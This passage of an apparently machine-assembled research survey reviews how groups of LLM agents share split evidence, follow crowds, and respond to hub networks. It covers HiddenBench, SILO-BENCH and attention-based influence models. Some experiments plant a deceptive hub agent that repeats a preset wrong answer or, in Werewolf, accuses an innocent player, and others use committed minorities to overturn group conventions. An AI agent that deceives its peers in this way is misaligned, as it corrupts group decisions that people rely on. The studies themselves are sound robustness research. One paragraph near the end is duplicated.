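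Human markets partly corrected themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split the recommendations or downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, and compared how each half ranked the songs with the songs' independent ranking. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the later choices were closer to the independent ranking. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. For the language models, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. A longer run might still have produced some correction.

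More capable models followed the crowd less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Models without reasoning diverged 3.2 times as far as reasoning models under strong influence and 2.4 times as far under weak influence. The most capable model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to keep falling. However, lower susceptibility didn't guarantee that a group corrected itself.

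The comparison with people is inexact because the human participants heard music, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and decided how many to sample. They also tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, whereas most of the models hardly did. When a list was ranked by popularity, people may therefore have been responding partly to position, in which case the comparison understates how much more susceptible the models are to popularity.

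These results seem to conflict with Arghal and colleagues' finding that a contrary signal easily breaks a model out of a cascade. One possible reason is that agents in the Music Lab rarely saw such a signal. The counts influenced which four songs each agent read, and agents couldn't recommend songs they hadn't read. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability both fell, though the main patterns remained.

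### Collecting independent answers first

An operator can prevent early answers from influencing later ones by having every agent answer before it sees the other agents' answers. In the independent worlds, this made a group's result far more repeatable. The result isn't necessarily more accurate, because copies of one model can consistently make the same mistake.

For questions with a correct answer, the argument for independent voting is mainly theoretical. Nine agents with log files who vote independently are right with probability 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the ninth Bayesian agent in a line. In practice the gain can be small. Ferreira and colleagues found that voting beat debate by one point.

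An operator gets this benefit by storing the first answers and counting them, whatever the agents say later. It is less clear whether answering first also protects an agent's own judgment. In tests by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B switched its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. After opposing advice, its confidence in its first answer was 30 percentage points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible.

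This improvement comes from two errors that partly cancel. Seeing its own answer made the model 21 points too confident even when it received no advice. But the model didn't simply repeat whatever answer it saw. In a separate test that asked which of two numbers was even, it changed the displayed answer 75% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, and 9% of the time when the answer was its own.

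Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts meant to reduce conformity. Every prompt that clearly helped models keep right answers also made them less willing to accept corrections. The strongest, which asked models to reflect on their answer, raised the share of right answers they kept on general knowledge questions by 7.9 percentage points, but reduced their acceptance of right answers from peers by 15.3 points.

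Working through the question step by step avoided this trade-off, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. In those subjects, models kept their right answers 7.2 points more often and accepted corrections 9.6 points more often. On questions that depend on recall, neither rate changed significantly. Hussain and Nielbo recommend that agents that can reliably derive an answer do so before they see their peers' answers. Their experiment didn't test that order, because the peers' answers were already in the prompt when the models began to reason.

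First answers may also leave out some of what a model knows. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, find that each agent in a discussion is continually drawn toward its own hidden belief, whatever its neighbours say. This belief can be far from the agent's opening answer, and its confidence in the right answer can then rise above any agent's starting level, which is impossible under naive averaging. An operator who counts only the opening answers would miss such gains, so it makes sense to keep those answers and still let the agents talk.

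## Experiments with evidence split among agents

Each log file in the outage example points to an answer by itself, so an agent that sees only a few of them still does better than chance. Other evidence is useful only in combination. In a hidden profile, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by pooling the facts that each holds separately. Social psychologists have used such tasks since 1985 to study how human groups share information.

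*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapted the idea for AI agents as HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In one task, four agents choose among three places of refuge. All four know that West City, across a bridge, and East Town, beyond a tunnel, are better equipped than North Hill, but North Hill is the right choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts mean that the bridge will flood. The other two agents know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire is blocking the truck, which together rule out East Town.

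### The path of a single clue

The fact about the dam can get lost at several points. The agent that holds it may never mention it, or may say only which town it prefers. An agent that relays it may leave it out of a summary. The agent that decides may ignore it, or read it and draw the wrong conclusion. The observation graph determines whether the fact can reach the deciding agent and how many agents must relay it, but the other steps depend on the agents and the form of their messages.

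Relays matter more when the group needs every clue than in the outage example, where the remaining log files still point to the answer if one goes missing. Suppose nine agents hold one clue each, and every summary keeps a given clue with probability 0.95. The hub of a star reads the other eight messages directly, so it gets all nine clues. In the nine-agent hierarchy, six workers' clues each pass through one supervisor's summary, so the top agent gets all nine with probability 0.74. In a chain, the first agent's clue passes through seven summaries, the second agent's through six, and so on. That makes 28 chances to lose a clue, so the last agent gets all nine with probability 0.24.

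A short route doesn't help if agents don't share their clues. If each agent mentions its clue with probability 0.9, the hub of the star receives all eight clues with probability only 0.43.

### Agents that don't mention what they know

In HiddenBench, all the agents take part in one discussion, so the graph doesn't keep any agent from the evidence. Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. After discussion, agents with split clues were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the clues. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67% in groups and 98% when a single agent had all the clues.

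The tasks exaggerate how often such gaps occur in practice, because GPT-4.1 wrote most of them and the researchers selected for large gaps. Of 200 candidates, they kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the clues and usually failed with only their own share. But people show a similar gap. On three tasks, human groups were right 39% of the time after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had all the clues.

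The researchers then varied the discussion while leaving the links among the four GPT-4.1 agents unchanged.

| Change | Tasks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 15 rounds of discussion instead of 5 | 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 20 rounds instead of 15 | 3 | 23% | 13% |
| The prompt mentions that agents have different information | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| The prompt asks agents to share everything they know | 3 | 23% | 47% |
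| One of the four agents argues against the others | 3 | 23% | 49% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion in each round | 18 | 4% | 24% |
| Each agent's first message contains all its facts | 18 | 4% | 93% |

The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 17% to 98% in the same test. It scored 55% on the full set of tasks, so its starting point on these 18 was unusually low, and the average gain from full disclosure is probably smaller. More rounds made much less difference than the content of the first message.

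Transcripts suggest that clues may stay hidden because weaker groups agree on an option before the separate facts come up. Stronger groups pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for more. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that, on HiddenBench and a hiring task, groups also benefit less from discussion when members keep their disagreement to themselves. Adding a dissenter doesn't always help. It doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

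Larger groups tended to do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. The evidence for a steady decline is weak, because each group size had different tasks, the larger sizes had only five tasks each, and groups of six gained more than groups of five. HiddenBench's standard discussion has no hub. Kaixuan Liu and colleagues have run its tasks on hub networks and tested a misleading hub in a related debate.

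### What a message has to contain

Even an agent that shares information may send the wrong kind of message. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe two agents that must decide whether a shop delivered the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 0.5 whatever it sees. The agents therefore learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, but they can determine whether the connector is right if they tell each other the types.

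Chu and Shen measure the information that accurate probability reports lose as

I(Y; U | S, P),

where Y is the right answer, U is all the private evidence, S is what everyone knows and P is the set of reports. This is how much the evidence reveals about the answer beyond what the reports already reveal. It is zero for the log files, whose errors are independent given the truth. For the connectors it is ln 2, the entire uncertainty in an even yes-or-no question. In nine versions of a task that mixed the two kinds of evidence, the formula predicted Qwen3.5-27B's actual loss to within 0.02.

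On 60 product-matching questions, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B each scored 44 when a program combined the agents' probabilities as well as possible, and 60 when one agent read the underlying specifications. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better reasoning by the senders would not have helped. Dasaratha and He's result that a chain of stated beliefs uses every signal therefore depends on the kind of evidence, because with clues like the connectors the same chain can pass on no information.

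Sometimes an agent can't tell which fact matters until another agent asks. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent knows an error code and another holds a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries. The manual's holder needs to send only one bit if it learns the code first, but otherwise its message has to cover every entry. With a limit of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), both Qwen models answered 100 of 100 questions when the agent with the code wrote first, compared with 74 when the manual's holder sent entries without knowing the code.

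Asking requires arrows in both directions, so it is impossible in a one-way chain. It wasn't needed when a program compressed the manual into a compact code, because the whole table then fitted within the limit and both methods answered all 50 sampled questions. Gemma gained nothing from being able to ask because it left the error code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges.

### When the data arrive and the answer is still wrong

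SILO-BENCH, by Liu, Yang and colleagues, has 30 computing tasks, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, and divides each task's data equally among 2 to 100 agents. In 1,620 runs, the average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for gpt-oss-120b and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. A run fully succeeds only if every agent submits the right answer, which is stricter than requiring it only from a lead agent.

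The researchers classified failures in about 300 runs, some of which failed in several ways. In 37% of the runs, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough others. One agent in a group of 100 did so after contacting only 28, and gave 208 instead of 114. In 30%, the agents never agreed. In 29%, an agent had received all the data it needed, according to the logs, but computed the wrong result, such as 619 instead of 620. Using a program to do the arithmetic could fix these calculation errors, but changing the graph wouldn't.

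Comparing groups with a single agent that holds all the data shows how much of their failure comes from working as a group. On the hardest tasks, one gpt-oss-120b agent solved 80% of the two-agent problems, while a pair solved 41%. On the 50-agent problems, the single agent solved 27% and the group solved none. The data set grows with the group, so part of the decline in larger groups comes from the larger problem rather than worse coordination.

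A model can also fail to read evidence correctly because it has too little computation. With Chu and Shen's largest manual, which had 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5-27B received the complete compressed table and answered 22 of 25 questions. It answered all 25 when allowed eight times as many reasoning tokens.

A group of agents can also answer correctly after losing some of the evidence. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided reliable medical records and disaster reports among agents, then asked the group to answer a question and to reconstruct the full set of facts. Compared with having all the facts in one place, splitting them reduced reconstruction quality by about 34% but answer accuracy by only 7–12%. Many questions could be answered with only some of the facts. Tests that score only the answer can therefore make a graph look better at preserving evidence than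 it is.

### Which tasks suit a star, a chain or full exchange

SILO-BENCH sorts its tasks by how much the agents have to exchange.

| Task | Graph that suits it | What passes between agents | Success of DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Finding a maximum, counting votes or words | Star | One short result from each agent | 62% |
| Running totals, moving averages | Chain | A few numbers between neighbours | 35% |
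| Sorting, multiplying matrices, tracing connections in a network | All-to-all | Potentially any item between any two agents | 12% |

Suppose nine agents hold 100 numbers each. To find the largest number, each of the eight outer agents in a star sends its maximum to the hub, which compares those eight numbers with its own maximum. To compute running totals, each agent in a chain adds its numbers to the total it receives and passes the result to the next agent, so eight messages are enough.

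Sorting doesn't reduce to short results in this way. The hub of a star would have to read 800 numbers and put all 900 in order. With all-to-all exchange, each agent can sort one range of values and receive only the numbers in that range, about 89 from the others on average. This takes up to 72 messages but spreads the work. However, SILO-BENCH requires every agent to submit the full sorted list, so each agent still has to do much of the reading that dividing the work would have avoided.

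The success rates aren't a comparison of different graphs, because the agents chose whom to contact. They mostly chose sensibly. When 20 DeepSeek agents looked for a maximum, nearly all wrote to one agent, which became the hub. For running totals, most messages went to neighbours. But on the hardest tasks, groups where a leader emerged did worse, because the leader had more data than it could handle.

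Agents exchanged more messages on harder tasks, but the number did not grow in proportion to group size. In the DeepSeek groups of 100, each agent sent an average of about 14 messages, too few to reach the other 99 directly. The best way of sending messages differed by model. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts (40%, against 39% for direct messages and 32% for shared files), and gpt-oss-120b did best with direct messages (20%, against 14% for broadcasts and 16% for shared files).

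### Sparse and complete graphs on a shared question

Most direct comparisons of graphs give all agents the same question and no private evidence. An early example is *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024). Six GPT-3.5 agents answered mathematics questions, read some of the others' answers, revised their own and then voted. Each graph began from the same first answers, so differences between graphs couldn't come from one having better first answers.

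| Others that each agent reads | Algebra (MATH) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Input tokens saved |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 5 (complete graph) | 64.0% | 84.5% | – |
| 4 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 13–15% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 29% |
| 2 (ring) | 66.0% | 84.5% | 42–44% |

With 100 questions per test, differences of two or three points are weak evidence that any graph is more accurate. The reduction in reading is clearer, since agents on a ring read two answers instead of five. When groups mixed different models, they did better with the stronger models in the more central positions.

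Later researchers built systems that design a graph for each task. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) examines whether such systems beat a simple sparse graph, and finds that sending each agent's messages to randomly chosen, distinct peers improves cost-efficiency. A random sparse graph may be a good default when all agents have read the same question, but it is riskier when one agent holds a clue that the others need, because the clue may have to pass through several agents to reach them all.

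### Stars, full exchange and independent teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams of agents on practical tasks with tools. It tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In centralised teams, an orchestrator directs the other agents in a star. In decentralised teams, the agents debate on a complete graph. In independent teams, the agents work alone and an aggregator combines their outputs.

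| Tasks | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

In most rows, the choice between a star and a complete graph matters less than whether the task can be divided. In financial analysis, one agent can study company filings while another reads the news, so the team gathers evidence that a single agent would find late or not at all. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, but the teams made looking up a recipe, checking the inventory and building the object separate assignments, and used much of their budget on messages. Across all six sets of tasks, the sixth of which was command-line work, the average effect of using a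 team was close to zero.

Kim and colleagues capped total reasoning steps at the same number for each team and each single agent. This removes one advantage that teams often have, but leaves each team member with fewer steps than the single agent. The experiment therefore shows when to divide a fixed budget, not whether extra agents with budgets of their own would help. Coordination still raised running costs by 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised ones, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for a "hybrid" that combined a star with some direct links between subagents.

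The poor results of independent teams don't count against independent voting, because the aggregator only joined the agents' outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote. Kim and colleagues also estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times, and attribute the lower figure to the orchestrator's checks. Those factors come from the extra text that coordination failures produced. The teams' actual error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, and the amplification factors didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis controlled for other measures.

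### Eight graphs with the same number of arrows

A complete graph has more arrows than a star, so switching from one to the other also changes how much agents read. Mason and Watts avoided this in an experiment published in 2012 by placing groups of 16 people on eight graphs in which everyone saw exactly three others. The graphs had no hubs, and the average distance between people ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. Over 15 rounds, participants searched a hidden landscape for its highest point, and saw which places their neighbours had tried and what they had earned there. Groups with shorter average distances earned more.

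In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated this with gpt-oss-120b in 480 games on new landscapes. The graph had no detectable effect. In 7,677 of 7,680 opening moves, agents chose the exact centre of the map, so at first they had almost no different information to share on any graph.

The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling agents to choose their first point at random. Average payoffs rose by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Agents now did better in graphs with shorter paths, but average payoffs still differed by less than 3 points across the eight graphs. In this experiment, making the agents collect different evidence affected payoffs more than changing the graph did.

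How agents used the evidence also mattered. The language models moved next to a spot that a neighbour had just tried in 77–86% of cases, compared with 54% for people. Two statistical search programs, which used Bayesian methods to combine their own and their neighbours' results, did so about 75% of the time. But copying correlated much more strongly with high payoffs for these programs (0.87–0.90) than for the language models (0.25 with the original prompt and 0.42 with random starts). The programs found a point within one unit of the maximum in at least 91% of games, compared with 62–76% for the language models with random starts. He and colleagues used only one language model and one basic prompt, so a different model might make more sensible first moves without being told to.

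### Passing original messages further

If relays lose evidence, an agent can read the original messages as well as the summaries. *MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets each agent see the messages of its direct sources and of their sources, which in effect adds arrows to the graph. A small model merges similar messages to keep the text short.

With seven Gemma 2 27B agents, the method raised average accuracy on six standard benchmarks from 77.3% to 79.1% when the graph had about 30% of the possible arrows, and to 78.3% when it had all of them. In the full graph, each agent already receives messages directly from every earlier one, so forwarding adds no messages and the gain must come from the merging step or from chance. Forwarding may therefore explain only part of the improvement in the sparse graph. All the agents also saw the full question, so these tests don't measure the method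 where it should help most, when a distant agent holds the only copy of a clue.

Going back three steps gave no consistent advantage over two. The method helped DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, less. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.7 on another, while the amount of text the agents read grew by 23% and 17%. Merging took about 80 seconds on a sample question with seven Gemma agents.

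Forwarding whole answers can also create double counting. Suppose nine agents with log files form a chain, and each reads the two agents before it. Agents that know the graph can correct for the overlap. Naive agents add up the log-odds of every belief they see, so the ninth agent counts the first file 34 times, the second 21 times and the last two once each. This reduces the effective sample size from 9 to 4.1, and it stays below 4.3 however long the chain grows. Agents can avoid double counting by forwarding each agent's own evidence with a label, instead of an answer that already draws on earlier ones.

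### Deciding when agents speak and when they vote

Li, Naito and Shirado tested another remedy, which keeps the graph the same but has agents exchange facts for two rounds before deciding. In each round, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted. On the 18 HiddenBench tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 4% to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure takes only three passes, so longer discussion can't explain the gain. Unlike full disclosure, it doesn't require agents to send all their evidence, which matters when the evidence is too long to share.

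*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that chooses who speaks next and what to ask. After every message, each agent privately reports how probable it finds each option. The controller looks for warning signs, such as strong agreement with little new evidence. It can then ask for a new fact, invite a quiet agent to speak, ask for an explanation of a disagreement or challenge the leading answer. The first two requests go to the agent that has spoken least, and the last two go to the agent that disagrees most with the group. All agents read the same transcript, so the observation graph doesn't change.

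Across 12 models on HiddenBench, discussion in a fixed order led to the right decision 26% of the time on average. A controller that followed simple fixed rules reached 83%, slightly better than a controller run by a language model. In tests that removed one of the controller's actions at a time, accuracy fell most when the controller could no longer invite quiet agents to share evidence.

For 11 of the 12 models, the best controller matched or beat agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them. This is possible because an agent can misread a long list of facts that a discussion would present one by one.

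The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because the controller tries out the alternatives and records how each would change the agents' beliefs before the group commits to an action. The two sets of scores also seem to come from different numbers of runs, since the controllers' scores are all multiples of 1/45 and those for fixed-order discussion are multiples of 1/195. The tasks may therefore not have been identical.

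### Results with newer models

The gap on HiddenBench persists with newer models. Babu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-v4-Pro groups scored 43% with fixed-order discussion, while agents that had all the facts scored 95%. Li, Naito and Shirado found a higher group score for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Groups do better when the procedure makes agents exchange evidence before they discuss it. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro on 120 stories about an object that moves from place to place. Five agents each saw part of the story, and in each story three of them had together seen enough to work out where the object ended up. Agents named the right place about 7% of the time from their own observations alone, and most said they didn't know. They then received one another's testimony and discussed it for three rounds. When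 all five were honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. Most of the other runs ended without agreement. The models used little or no reasoning, so these figures may understate what they can do.

In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined dependent reports almost perfectly, but those models received every report in one prompt. An agent with one piece of a hidden profile must first infer that the other agents don't have that piece.

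## How hubs gain influence in groups of AI agents

In most of the experiments on split evidence, the agents had equal positions because they shared one discussion or saw the same number of colleagues. A hub makes those positions unequal, and its effect depends first on the direction of its links. It may collect evidence from many agents, broadcast its own view to many agents, or do both.

Suppose the nine outage investigators form a star. If the hub only collects, it reads the other eight answers and is right with probability 0.83, but the outer agents learn nothing and stay at 0.65. If the hub only broadcasts, each outer agent has two files, its own and the hub's. A second, equally reliable file doesn't improve an agent's chance of choosing the right answer, so all nine agents stay at 0.65. If the hub does both, as in the earlier star, all nine reach 0.83.

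### From exposure to realized influence

These figures assume that agents respond correctly to what they see. But an arrow shows only possible influence, and the agents in Saab and Abdallah's word game hardly ever adopted the words they saw from other model families. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Kaixuan Liu and colleagues try to use the messages agents exchange to calculate their actual influence.

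The calculation starts with agent i's exposure to agent j, which is the number of messages i has received from j. Old or poor messages can be given less weight. Dividing this exposure by i's total exposure to all its sources gives j's share, Wᵢⱼ.

The next quantity is social power, which is high for an agent if many others are exposed to it, especially others who have high social power themselves. For a group of n agents, agent j's social power is

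πⱼ = (1 − ζ)/n + ζ Σᵢ πᵢWᵢⱼ,

where ζ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If ζ is zero, all agents have equal power. The measure closely resembles PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages.

Multiplying exposure by social power gives a score, sᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼπⱼ, for each source that agent i sees. The last step turns these scores into shares of agent i's attention:

Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ sᵢₖ^(1/β).

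The table shows how an agent divides its attention among three sources with scores of 4, 2 and 1, where β is the attention width.

| Attention width β | Source with score 4 | Source with score 2 | Source with score 1 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.1 (narrow) | 99.9% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 10 (wide) | 36% | 33% | 31% |

The shares for all the agents form the influence matrix C, which replaces the fixed weights in naive averaging. If agents keep averaging with C, the group's influence weights are again the stationary distribution of C.

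### Why both narrow attention and uneven graphs waste evidence

Suppose attention is narrow, the hub is every other agent's top source, and the hub's own top source is one favourite agent. If every agent gives at most a share ρ of its attention to sources other than its top one, the hub and its favourite together hold at least 1 − ρ of the influence. Even if they split this equally, the squared influence weights add up to at least (1 − ρ)²/2, and so

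N_eff ≤ 2 / (1 − ρ)².

If ρ is at most one half, the effective sample size can't exceed 8, however many agents there are. As ρ approaches zero, the effective sample size approaches 2, because only the signals of the hub and the agent it favours still count.

With very wide attention, each agent gives equal weight to everyone it sees. If observation is mutual, an agent's influence is then proportional to its number of contacts, dᵢ, and the effective sample size approaches

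(Σdᵢ)² / Σdᵢ².

This equals the number of agents only if every agent has the same number of contacts. On a star, the result is the same as for naive averaging with equal weights, so wide attention helps little when the star is large. To use all their evidence, averaging agents need both wide attention and a graph that gives each of them equally many contacts.

Kaixuan Liu and colleagues calculated the effective sample size for groups of 12. It rose from 3.0 to 9.8 as attention widened on a heavy-tailed network, but was 12 however wide attention was on a network where everyone had the same number of contacts.

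### A confidently wrong hub

The main test used hidden-profile tasks from HiddenBench with 24 agents, all running on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024. The hub read no messages and repeated a preset wrong answer in every round. When attention widened from 0.1 to 10, the group's accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.73. A separate breakdown by group size shows a rise from 0.05 to 0.77 for 24 agents.

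Narrow attention lowered accuracy much less when the hub was an ordinary agent. In groups of eight, accuracy under narrow attention was 0.58 with an ordinary agent as the hub and 0.08 with the wrong agent as the hub. Under wide attention, the two kinds of group were about equally accurate (0.72 and 0.73).

In a second test, agents played Werewolf, a game in which villagers pool their alibis to identify a hidden deceiver. The deceiver was the hub and accused an innocent player. In six-player games, the village convicted the deceiver 87% of the time under wide attention and never under narrow attention. In 16-player games, the figures were 59% and 0%. When the deceiver accused nobody in the larger game, the village still convicted it only 16% of the time under narrow attention, so most of the loss in that game came from alibis that villagers never read.

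Software, not the language model, set the attention width in these tests. It ranked each agent's sources by their share of the agent's attention and added their messages to the prompt until they covered 90% of the total. Under narrow attention, agents saw only the hub's message, so the experiment changed the observation graph itself. It shows that a small model usually follows a wrong hub when it sees only that hub's message. It doesn't show how far a model concentrates on a hub when it can read everyone's messages, which is the important question for systems in which agents share a full transcript.

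The theory is also only loosely connected to these tasks. Kaixuan Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the agents' real beliefs and those predicted by averaging is at most

δ / (1 − λ),

where δ is the largest error in predicting any agent's next belief and λ is the most weight that any agent gives to others instead of its own first belief. In the discussion tasks, the model assumes that agents keep no weight on their first belief, so λ is 1 and the bound is infinite. It therefore says nothing about these tasks. In a separate test with numerical estimates, where agents did keep some weight on their first belief, the averaging model explained 74% of the variation in the groups' answers.

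Wide attention didn't always help, either. With an ordinary hub, accuracy in groups using Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.55 to 0.33 as attention widened, perhaps because this model handles long prompts less well. In a debate where all agents had the full question and kept their own answers, widening attention with a wrong hub raised accuracy by only 0.07. All these models are small and old by current standards, and a stronger model might detect that the hub gives no evidence for its answer.

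### Putting a price on attention

Kaixuan Liu and colleagues also propose a rule that equalises influence without redesigning the graph. Each source has a penalty, which starts at 1. Readers divide the weight they would normally give a source by its penalty, then rescale their weights to add up to 1. After each round, the software multiplies each source's penalty by the total attention it received. If eight agents give the hub their full attention, for example, its penalty rises eightfold, and readers shift toward sources with lower penalties.

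If the prices settle, every source receives total attention of exactly 1. Averaging agents then have equal influence weights, and the effective sample size equals the number of agents. Under narrow attention, the rule raised accuracy from 0.10 to 0.61 over a discussion among 24 agents on HiddenBench. In the 16-player Werewolf games, which had fewer rounds, it raised accuracy only from 0.05 to 0.18.

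The rule can do harm when attention is already wide. In six-player Werewolf, fully settled prices cut the village's success rate under wide attention from 87% to 48%. Equal influence is also the wrong goal if some agents have better evidence than others. A version of the rule for that case makes each agent's influence proportional to the precision of its signal, but an operator must know those precisions in advance.

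### Agents that never change their minds

The wrong hub in these tests is what opinion dynamics researchers call a stubborn agent, one that influences others but never updates its own belief. Under naive averaging, a stubborn hub in the star of nine has all the influence instead of 36%. Each outer agent moves halfway toward the hub each round, so after seven rounds its own signal makes up less than 1% of its belief. If one outer agent is also stubborn and disagrees with the hub, the other seven still adopt the hub's belief because they observe only the hub.

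According to *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013), each ordinary agent that a stubborn agent can reach ends up with a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions. The evidence that ordinary agents started with has no effect on their final opinions. A stubborn agent's weight for a given ordinary agent is the probability that a random path traced backwards from the ordinary agent, from reader to source, reaches that stubborn agent before any other. At each step, the next source is chosen with probability proportional to the attention the reader gives it.

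In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010), agents meet at random and move toward each other's beliefs. When stubborn agents disagree, ordinary agents' beliefs keep fluctuating and never reach consensus. A conference version, *Opinion fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2011), adds that if opinions spread quickly through a large network and only a small share of its links lead to stubborn agents, most ordinary agents' beliefs have about the same mean and variance, regardless of the agents' positions.

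In the related voter model, an agent copies one randomly chosen neighbour instead of averaging. *Winning Opinion in the Voter Model* (2024) recounts the classical result that a single stubborn agent eventually converts the whole population. The agent doesn't have to be a hub, but a well-placed one can convert others faster. Position matters more when stubborn agents hold opposing views, because it affects how much of the population each side wins.

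Yildiz, Ozdaglar, Acemoglu and their co-authors studied where to place stubborn agents in this model in a 2013 paper. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) describes that paper as part of a wider literature on placing agents for maximum influence. The best position depends on how many contacts it has and where the opposing agents are. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that agents with many contacts are good candidates.

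These results don't apply to Bayesian agents that know how the hub behaves. If they know it never updates, they count its evidence only once, however often it repeats its message. If they know its answer was fixed in advance, they ignore it.

### How many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested stubborn agents in simulated populations of 10,000. In the game, two connected agents each choose one of two words, such as "tall" or "short", and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Running a language model for every choice would have cost too much, so the researchers used an earlier record of how likely GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 each were to choose each word, given every possible memory.

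All the ordinary agents began with memories of agreeing on one of two words, while a committed minority always chose the other. The researchers looked for the smallest minority that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs. In the most uneven network, half the agents had four or five contacts and a few had up to 100. The table gives the median across models and words.

| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | Nearly even network |
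| :- | :- | :- |
| Agents with the most contacts | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with the fewest contacts | 35% | 15% |

These differences seem to come mostly from how often each agent takes part in the game. On the uneven network, the best-connected 3% have about 55 contacts each, against an average of 8.6, so they account for about 16% of all contacts. A random 16% of agents also account for 16%, and the least-connected 35% for about 17%. On the nearly even network, the corresponding share is about 13% for all three positions. In the median case, committed agents therefore needed about the same share of conversations wherever they were in the network, and each hub had more conversations.

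The size of the minority needed also depended on the word being overturned. When committed agents were placed at random on the most uneven network, overturning the word that a model prefers took a larger minority than overturning the other word in 37 of 44 combinations of model and word pair. For six word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the word that Llama prefers less after a population had settled on it. In 27 combinations of model, word, network and position, at least 95% of the population had to be committed.

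For six pairs of words, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 overturned a population's choice when it had settled on the word that Llama prefers less. But 27 combinations of model, word, network and position required at least 95% of the population to be committed.

However, neither word is correct, and agents score only by matching, so it makes sense for them to switch when they keep meeting agents who use the other word. The experiment shows how easily well-placed agents can redirect a group whose aim is to agree, but it can't show whether they could override private evidence about a question with a right answer.

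### Hubs that nobody planned

Agents may create hubs themselves if they can choose whom to observe. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) grew networks of 200 agents, starting from an empty network. Each new agent saw the existing links and chose whom to connect to. All the models tested, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose well-connected agents more often than they would have by chance. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, had the weakest preference.

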